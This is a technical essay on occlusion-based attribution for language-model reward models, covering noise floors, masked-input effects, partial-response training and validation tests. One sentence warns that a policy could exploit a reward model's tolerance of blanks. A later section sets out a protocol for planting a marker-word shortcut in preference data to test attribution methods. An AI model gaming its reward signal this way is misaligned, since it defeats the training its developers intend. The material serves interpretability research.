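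Even a small length bonus could distort occlusion scores. If a reward model adds 0.005 points per token, deleting a 40-token sentence lowers the score by 0.2, regardless of its content. Long sentences would then look more valuable than short ones.

Deletion can also change the end of the text, where the model computes its score. The last token is usually a special end-of-text token, as Zang and colleagues describe. If an analyst cuts off the end of a response without restoring this token, the score is computed from the state at an ordinary word. Restoring the token helps, but it then follows a different sentence.

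Xu and colleagues' results are consistent with an ending effect but don't prove one. For three of their four reward models, removing the second half of the steps reduced best-of-N accuracy by about one point more than removing the first half. But the second half contains the final answer, so the missing answer could explain the whole difference. P2T's poor results with an end-of-turn token as the null token also suggest that markers of completeness affect credit.

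A simple control for length is to delete a neutral unit of the same length from a nearby position. Suppose a response scores 3.5.

| Text | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5 | – |
| Without the 20-token sentence under study | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Without a neutral 20-token sentence | 3.3 | 0.2 |

The corrected occlusion score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The original text's score cancels in this subtraction, so 0.6 is also the difference between the scores of the two shortened texts, which have the same length. If both deletions leave the last sentence and the end-of-text token in place, the two texts also have the same ending.

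Many responses have no neutral sentence to delete, so the analyst can first insert one, such as "This question comes up in many different situations", and score every version with it in place. The filler itself may lower the score, in which case deleting it raises the score and the correction goes in the wrong direction. Taking the median drop over several fillers reduces this risk. Moving the same filler from the middle of the response to the end, and deleting it there, gives an estimate of the ending effect.

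### How large must an occlusion score be?

Even after these corrections, a reward model's score may change in response to edits that should not affect it. The noise floor is the size of change that such edits often produce, and an occlusion score below it is weak evidence that the unit matters.

One of reWordBench's transformations is almost identical to occlusion. It deletes one random word from the prompt and one from the response, and tries again if the meaning changes too much. Wu and colleagues treat the resulting change in ranking as a sign of brittleness, while an occlusion study would treat the change in score as the word's contribution. Both interpretations can be partly right, so the effect of deleting a particular word has to be compared with the effects of many random deletions to see whether it stands out.

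The main reWordBench results give accuracy, not changes in score, but a rough calculation can convert one into the other. Assume that the score gaps between better and worse responses follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Assume also that a harmless edit adds an independent random error, with standard deviation s, to each score. Then

accuracy before = Φ(μ / τ)

accuracy after = Φ(μ / √(τ² + 2s²)),

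where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Wu and colleagues trained a standard reward model from a Llama 3 model, and its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 93.6% to 88.6% after paraphrasing. The first figure implies μ = 1.52τ, and the second implies μ = 1.21√(τ² + 2s²). Solving for s gives about 0.36μ, so the typical error in one score is roughly a third of the average gap between a better and a worse response.

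| Type of prompt | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, paraphrased | Estimated error, as a share of the average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 88.6% | 0.36 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 81.7% | 0.45 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 72.8% | 0.94 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 64.0% | 1.5 |

These estimates could be too low or too high. If a paraphrase shifts both scores together, the shift doesn't affect accuracy, so the scores move more than estimated. If paraphrasing removes real differences in quality, some of what is counted as error is a correct change in score. Still, on difficult prompts the error appears to exceed the average gap between the two scores.

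Suppose the average gap for ordinary chat is 3 points. The error from paraphrasing a whole response then has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and 95% of changes would fall within 2.1 points of zero. Occlusion usually changes much less text. If a response has 12 sentences, and the errors from rewriting each one are independent and equally large, the standard deviation for one sentence is smaller by a factor of √12. For one token out of 300, the factor is √300 under the same assumptions.

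| Text changed | Standard deviation of the error | Rough noise floor (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| One sentence of 12 | 0.31 | 0.6 |
| One token of 300 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

In the previous section's example, the average sentence added 0.25 points and the average token 0.01. Both are well below their floors, so only unusually important sentences or tokens would stand out. The floor estimates for sentences and tokens depend heavily on the assumption of independence. A single odd token can affect how the reward model processes everything after it, so the real floor for tokens is probably higher than 0.12.

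Training can partly reduce the score changes caused by paraphrasing. Wu and colleagues added a penalty on the squared difference between a response's score and its paraphrase's. By the same calculation, the penalty reduced the error on ordinary chat from 0.36 to 0.20 of the average gap. It made little difference on difficult chat, where paraphrasing still lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, compared with 6.6 for the standard model.

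It is better to measure the floor directly for the reward model in question:

1. Make many harmless edits of about the same size as the units under study, such as swapping synonyms or deleting inserted fillers, at random positions.
2. Score each edited text and record the change.
3. Subtract the median change, which removes a shared effect such as a bonus for length, from both these changes and the occlusion scores.
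4. Take the size that 95% of the harmless changes stay below as the floor.

The 95% threshold is suitable for testing one chosen unit. If none of 300 tokens mattered, about 15 would still exceed it by chance. A stricter threshold needs more harmless edits. With 50 edits, the smallest p-value the formula in *Reward Auditor* can give is 1/51, or about 0.02, while a simple correction for 300 tests requires 0.05/300, or about 0.00017. Reaching that level takes about 6,000 edits, so an analyst would have to pool them across many responses. For tests of 12 sentences instead of 300 tokens, the corrected threshold is about 0.004, which takes only 239 edits.

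## Whether scores on altered text can be trusted, and how to check

An occlusion score above the noise floor may still reflect something other than the loss of the word. Replacing a word with a blank both removes the word and inserts something that may never have appeared in the reward model's training data. The drop in score combines these two effects, and a single subtraction can't separate them.

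### What people take an importance score to mean

Researchers questioned whether results on altered inputs could be trusted for image and text classifiers long before anyone applied these methods to reward models. They usually argue that if a classifier does worse on masked inputs, nobody can tell whether the cause is the missing information or the unfamiliar kind of input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find that argument too weak. They point out that the cause is unambiguous for any one trained model, since replacing the words changed its prediction, and a model trained to handle masks would be a different model.

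Hase and colleagues object that an explanation may not mean what people take it to mean. Someone who reads that a word was "important" expects to learn how the model came to treat that word as evidence. That expectation holds if the importance score depends on the training data and what the model learned from them, but not if the score also depends on the random numbers that initialised the network, or on training settings that nobody chose with that word in mind. Hase and colleagues call explanations that fail in this way socially misaligned, a term they take from earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg.

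Their example is a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain its prediction for a word, an analyst replaces the word with a mask token and subtracts the new output from the original. Every explanation therefore depends on the classifier's output for the mask token, which never appeared in the dictionary. Suppose two copies of the classifier, trained from different random seeds, both give "superb" a 95% chance of being positive, but one gives the mask 40% and the other 80%. The importance of "superb" is then 55 points in one copy and 15 in the other, although both learned the same thing about the word.

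### Training on masked text

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose training the model on masked text as well as ordinary text. For every example in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. Across six text-classification datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on text with tokens removed by up to 22.9 points.

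They also tested how much the choice of replacement matters. They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, ten times each on two datasets, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and compared five ways of filling the gaps. Using the mask token, or stopping the network from attending to the removed positions, preserved accuracy best. On film reviews, replacing the embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token did. The same words were missing in both cases, so the difference must come from the replacement. Training the models on masked copies almost eliminated the differences between replacements.

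Filling the gaps with words from a language model did surprisingly badly, often more than 10 points worse than the best method. This isn't necessarily evidence against the fluent replacements described earlier. When a language model generates 80% of a review, the result may be readable but express the opposite opinion. Accuracy then falls because the meaning has changed, not because the text is unlike the classifier's training data.

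### What training on whole responses leaves open

For reward models, the corresponding argument comes from work on guiding a language model as it writes. The ARGS method leaves the language model unchanged and uses a reward model, trained only on complete responses, to score the text so far with each candidate next token added. In *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) state as a theorem that such a reward model may assign arbitrary scores to partial responses.

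The proof works by comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns. The score of a response can be written as the sum of a reward for each token, given the text before it. Preference training constrains only the total for the complete response, so there are many more unknown token rewards than equations to determine them. A three-token response that scores 3.0 could have token rewards of 1, 1 and 1, or 0, 0 and 3, or 50, −90 and 43, and all three would fit the preference data equally well. With rewards of 0, 0 and 3, the response scores zero until its last token, so ARGS would get no guidance before then.

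The argument also applies to responses with gaps. Suppose a reward model fits the data, and we add a function that is zero for every complete response and takes any value for text containing blanks. The training loss doesn't change, because the training data contain no text with blanks. A response of ten units has one complete version and 1,023 incomplete ones, and the training loss may not constrain the scores of any of the incomplete ones. This is less worrying for deletion than for masking, since removing one sentence from a long answer often leaves an ordinary, slightly shorter answer of a kind that appeared in training.

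But the theorem is about the loss, which doesn't determine a network's behaviour on its own. With a finite dataset, the same reasoning would imply that a reward model may give arbitrary scores to any complete response it hasn't seen. In fact, reward models judge new responses much better than chance, because networks apply what they learn to similar texts. The theorem therefore shows that the loss doesn't guarantee meaningful scores on altered text, but one has to measure how bad those scores are in practice.

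Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of summaries, cut most of them short, and asked two people which summary in each pair looked more promising. The reward model agreed with the people 80% of the time on complete summaries, and 50%, 43% and 50% of the time on summaries cut to a quarter, a half and three-quarters of their length. The results for the shortened summaries are close to chance, but they are imprecise. Each length had only ten pairs, and fewer after ties were removed, and the standard error with ten pairs is about 16 points.

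Their main results also suggest that the supposedly arbitrary partial scores contain some information. On Reddit summaries, ordinary sampling earned an average reward of −0.11, while ARGS, which uses these scores, earned 1.57. ARGS always takes the highest-scoring token, which may account for part of the gain. On English-to-German translation, however, ARGS did slightly worse than no guidance.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, cut pairs of assistant replies to the same length and checked whether reward models scored the beginning of the better reply higher. They did 57% of the time with 5 tokens and 60% with 50, close to what Nikulkov found halfway through responses. But when GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judged the fragments themselves, standing in for people, the reward models agreed with them more than 65% of the time at every length.

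A reward model's score for a truncated response seems to reflect how the existing text reads more than how the response will continue. This lends some support to occlusion, which doesn't require predicting later text. The support is weak because a truncated response still reads normally up to the cutoff, unlike a response with a blank in the middle.

### Training on partial responses

Rashid and colleagues deal with the problem by also training the reward model on the beginnings of responses. If people preferred response A to response B, the first 20 tokens of A are labeled better than the first 20 tokens of B, and likewise for other lengths. This label is often wrong for a particular pair, because two answers might open equally well and one might go wrong only in its last sentence.

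The wrong labels matter less over many pairs. If responses that begin like A beat responses that begin like B 60% of the time, then 60% of the labels favour A's opening, and training pushes the score difference towards log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Rashid and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the score difference exactly determines the probability that a response with one opening beats a response with the other.

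"Flexible enough" hides a difficulty, because each opening gets only one score. Suppose that the finished responses have these true scores:

- Opening A leads to a score of 4 or 0, with equal chances.
- Opening B always leads to 2.
- Opening C always leads to 0.

| Comparison | Probability that the response with the former opening wins | Score difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50% | 0 |
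| B against C | 88% | 2.0 |
| A against C | 74% | 1.05 |

If A equals B and B exceeds C by 2.0, then A must exceed C by 2.0, not 1.05. No set of scores fits all three rows, however large the network, so the trained scores are a compromise between them. The scores also depend on how the responses in the preference data continue. If a policy recovers from weak openings better than those responses did, the scores will undervalue its openings.

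The method helped on some tasks. On Reddit summaries, it raised the average reward from 1.57 to 2.06 when it chose tokens the same way as ARGS. On assistant dialogue, both methods scored −0.97, and even the version that sampled its tokens gained only 0.09.

Xie and colleagues start from a stricter goal, which they call score consistency. If one complete response scores at least as high as another, each opening of the first should also score at least as high as the opening of the same length from the second. They prove that a reward model with this property can guide a language model to the highest-scoring response. Taken literally, however, the property is nearly useless, because many openings must then have equal scores. Suppose two openings of the same length can each lead to good and bad responses. A good continuation of the first beats a bad continuation of the second, so the first opening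 must score at least as high as the second. The reverse is also true, so the two scores must be equal and can't help the language model choose between the openings.

Their training method is less strict. It cuts pairs of responses at random points and keeps the original labels, as Rashid and colleagues do, but it also uses a second, ordinary reward model to score the fragments. If those reference scores contradict the inherited label, the method drops the pair from training. It gives the remaining pairs more weight when their reference scores are further apart, so a gap of 3.0 points counts about 3.5 times as much as a gap of 0.5.

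The filter made a large difference. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged a 3-billion-parameter language model's guided responses on assistant dialogue to be at least as good as its unguided ones.

| What the search scores at each step | Ordinary reward model | Partial training with the filter | Partial training without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens (ARGS) | 56.3% | 57.0% | 46.0% |
| Single tokens, beam search | 61.7% | 62.3% | 56.0% |
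| Chunks of several tokens, beam search | 68.0% | 74.3% | 64.7% |
| Segments of varying length | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.7% |

In three of the four rows, inherited labels alone did worse than no partial training. Xie and colleagues show one unfiltered response, a recipe for scrambled eggs, that degenerates into "Stir stir stir". Even with the filter, the first 50 tokens of the better reply scored higher only about 65% of the time. Some of that shortfall is unavoidable, because 50 tokens are often not enough to tell which reply will be better. The filter also relies, a little awkwardly, on an ordinary reward model's scores for fragments, which the method is supposed to repair.

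Both papers describe training on text cut off at the end, which would help RED more than occlusion. To prepare a reward model for blanks, one could combine their approach with that of Hase and colleagues by masking random parts of both responses in a pair and keeping the preference label. The blank should then be a token the policy can't produce, because otherwise the policy might learn to exploit the reward model's tolerance of gaps.

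### True to the model or true to the data

An auditor of a finished reward model can't use this remedy, because retraining produces a different model from the one under audit. But if the question is what this particular model computes, any input is a fair one to try. Hase and colleagues concede that the cause of a drop in one trained model is unambiguous. Unfamiliar inputs may even be the most interesting ones, since policies in training drift towards text that the reward model has never seen, and an auditor would like to know how it scores such text.

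The alternative is to fill the gap according to what the remaining text normally implies. Chen and colleagues named this choice in the title of their 2020 paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* Sarpong and Commey call a value interventional if it fills a gap without regard to the rest of the input, and conditional if it averages only over inputs that match what remains. They note that the two agree only when the features are independent, which the words of a response never are.

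Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a citation and ignores tone. In the data, half the responses have both a citation and a formal tone, and the other half have neither.

| Parts known to be present | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Citation | 2 | 2 |
| Formal tone | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| **Shapley value of the citation** | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **Shapley value of the formal tone** | 0 | 0.5 |

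The interventional values correctly show that tone doesn't affect this model's score. The conditional values split the credit between tone and citation, because every formal response in these data contains a citation. But computing the interventional values requires scoring a formal response without a citation, which doesn't occur in the data.

Training a reward model on masked text moves it towards the conditional column. If a formal response with its citation blanked out is labelled as the better of its pair, the model learns to give it a high score. The blank is now familiar input, but the occlusion scores also reflect what each part of a text reveals about the rest, as well as what the model rewards.

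### Why the defence is weaker in training

An auditor has good reason to accept scores on altered text because they are what the model computes, but a trainer needs more than that because the policy will be trained on the numbers. Two reward models can give the same score to every response anyone would write and differ only in how they score text with blanks. Word A is worth 0.3 points and word B is worth 0.6.

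| | Effect of losing the word | Reaction to the blank | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, word A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Model 1, word B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Model 2, word A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Model 2, word B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

All four occlusion scores describe the models accurately. A policy trained with a single reward at the end of each response would learn exactly the same thing from either model, but one trained with dense rewards based on occlusion would learn to favour A from one model and B from the other. The models disagree only on the altered text, which the policy will never write.

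More data doesn't necessarily fix this, because if a blank in A's position consistently shifts the score, the shift doesn't average out. Methods that preserve the total reward, such as SCAR, limit the damage but don't remove it.

Conditional values don't solve the trainer's problem either, because in the citation example they would give half the credit to a formal tone that doesn't raise the reward model's score. Resampled endings suit a trainer better, but they take more computation.

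### Changing the replacement

The easiest check is to remove the same unit in several ways and see whether its score stays similar. This needs no retraining. Suppose two sentences give these drops.

| | Blank | Deletion | Neutral sentence instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sentence B | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

With blanks alone, B looks more important than A. Judging by the other columns, about a point of B's drop seems to come from the blank itself. For a response of 12 sentences, the full table takes 36 altered texts instead of 12, which is practical for an audit but probably not for every step of a training run.

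Stable scores are encouraging but not conclusive, because all three operations could break a link between neighbouring sentences, and the reward model might lower its score for the break each time. The replacements also measure slightly different things, so small differences between the columns are normal.

### Deletion curves

Many papers test an attribution method with a deletion curve, like the one Kim and colleagues used for resampling. Researchers remove the top-ranked units first and treat a faster drop in confidence as evidence of a better method. Two common versions are comprehensiveness, the drop in confidence after removing the top-ranked tokens (higher is better), and sufficiency, the drop after keeping only those tokens (lower is better).

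These tests have the same fault they are meant to detect. If a blank in one position itself lowers the reward model's score, occlusion ranks that position highly. The deletion test then blanks the same position, and its curve falls steeply. For the top-ranked unit, the test repeats the measurement that produced the ranking.

Hase and colleagues measured how much a classifier's training affects such tests. The table shows comprehensiveness, in percentage points of confidence, for ordinary BERT classifiers and for ones trained on masked copies. Random search tries many random sets of tokens and keeps the best. Parallel local search, their own method, improves several random sets step by step.

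| Dataset | Method | Ordinary training | Trained on masked copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | LIME | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| | Random search | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| | Parallel local search | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | LIME | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| | Random search | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| | Parallel local search | 72.8 | 47.8 |

On BoolQ, every method loses about a third of its score or more. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make the tests easier to pass, because it is easier to find a set of tokens whose removal pushes the classifier's confidence to an extreme. The change may also partly occur because a classifier trained on masked text learns to use several pieces of evidence where it used one before, so its confidence falls less when one is removed.

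In the sufficiency tests on SNLI, random search found small sets of tokens that left the ordinary classifier 1.5 points more confident than the full text did. With the classifier trained on masked copies, confidence fell by 15.4 points. An ordinary classifier can evidently be highly confident when given almost no text, so high confidence on a few remaining words is poor evidence that those words drove the original prediction.

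Random search also beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, with the same budget of about 1,000 passes through the network. It did so by guessing repeatedly and checking the guesses against the test itself. A method tuned to a deletion curve will score well on that curve whether or not it explains anything.

### Planted causes

A better test uses a model whose reasons the researchers already know. Bastings and colleagues proposed a protocol of this kind for text classifiers in 2022: plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model has learned it, and check whether an attribution method finds it. For a reward model, the steps might look like this:

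1. Choose an ordinary but uncommon word as a marker. In some training pairs, insert it into one response at random and label that response as preferred, whatever its quality.
2. Train the reward model on the planted pairs together with the normal ones.
3. Take new pairs and move the marker from one response to the other. If the preference follows the marker, the model has learned the rule.
4. Attribute the scores of new responses that contain the marker, and record how highly the marker ranks.

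In a 300-token response, random guessing would rank the marker first once in 300 attempts. If occlusion often ranks other tokens above a marker that has been shown to decide the preference, the reward model's reactions to the replacement are probably obscuring the marker's effect. Unlike a deletion curve, this test has a right answer that doesn't depend on how the reward model treats blanks.

Step 2 is essential. The quicker alternative, leaving the reward model unchanged and adding 2 points to its output whenever the marker is present, would make the test impossible to fail. Occlusion would detect the extra 2 points every time, however strangely the model treats blanks, because the bonus is added after the model computes its score.

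Different planted rules test different weaknesses. The table shows the ideal credit under each rule, assuming that the replacement itself does not affect the reward model's score.

| Planted rule | Single removals | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| One marker adds 2 points | 2 | 2 |
| Either of two markers adds 2 points, and having both adds no more | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Two markers add 2 points only when both are present | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
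| One marker subtracts 2 points | −2 | −2 |

The second row would show that single removals fail when content is repeated. The last row would identify methods that discard the sign, such as the magnitude version of P2T.

Passing a test on a model with a planted decisive word is limited evidence that a method works, because a single such word is much easier to find than the mixture of accuracy, tone and structure behind a typical preference. The test model is also not the one in use. Failing the test is more informative, because a method that misses an obvious cause is unlikely to find a subtle one.

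### Agreement between models

One can also compare attributions from several models. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) did this for eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, none of which was a reward model. They asked each model yes-or-no questions about short passages, deleted one sentence or word of the prompt at a time, and recorded how far the model's answer shifted towards "true" or "false". They then computed the squared correlation between each pair of models' shifts, which is the share of the variation in one model's shifts that a straight-line fit to the other's explains.

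| | Median agreement, sentences deleted | Median agreement, words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the unaltered questions | .718 | .719 |
| Effects of deletions | .451 | .168 |

Two models typically agreed far more on the answer than on which words mattered. The squared correlation for words was .168, which is an ordinary correlation of about 0.41, compared with 0.67 for sentences. The drop in correlation from sentences to words isn't measurement noise, because it was just as large among the open models, which give identical results every time.

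Much of the agreement on answers comes from the models getting the same questions right, which exaggerates the gap between the two rows. Among questions whose correct answer is "true", agreement on answers fell to .498, close to the .428 for sentence deletions. Among those whose answer is "false", it was .407, slightly below the .429 for deletions.

The .451 agreement is also not entirely due to content. Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's results among segments that had the same role in the prompt, such as the question itself, and for which both models had given the same answers. Agreement was still .175 after shuffling, mainly because deleting the question moves any model away from its answer. For sentences in the passage alone, agreement was .404 before shuffling and only .017 after, so the models did respond to some of the same content.

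Agreement also depended on the prompt. For one pair, Qwen 2.5-14B and GPT-4o, the researchers selected the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer. On these prompts, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence by word overlap. Qwen's rate fell to 47% on the other prompts. An attribution that rests on one dominant sentence is therefore more likely to carry over to another model.

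For reward models, these results favour sentences over tokens as units, in line with the compute requirements and noise floors in the previous sections. They can't show that any of the attributions is wrong, because two models may reach the same answer in different ways and deletion may describe both correctly. Comparing attribution methods on one model has a similar weakness. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5, but methods that define a missing word differently shouldn't be expected to agree.

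A sharper version of the check would use reward models that differ only in their random seed, since the seed is what Hase and colleagues suspect of influencing the scores. Divide each occlusion score into three parts: the effect of the content, a reaction to the replacement that all the models share, and a reaction that varies with the seed. If the parts are independent and have variances C, B and E, the correlation between two models is

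(C + B) / (C + B + E).

Suppose the variance in occlusion scores is C = 1 from content, B = 0.5 from a reaction to the altered text that all the models share, and E = 0.5 from differences between seeds. The correlation between seeds is then 0.75, although content accounts for only half the variance. Averaging over four models cuts the seed-dependent variance to 0.125 and raises the content's share to 62%, but it does not remove the shared reaction. Low agreement between seeds is a clear warning about the occlusion scores, provided that the same models agree on complete responses. High agreement still needs support from a test that changes the replacement or uses a planted cause.
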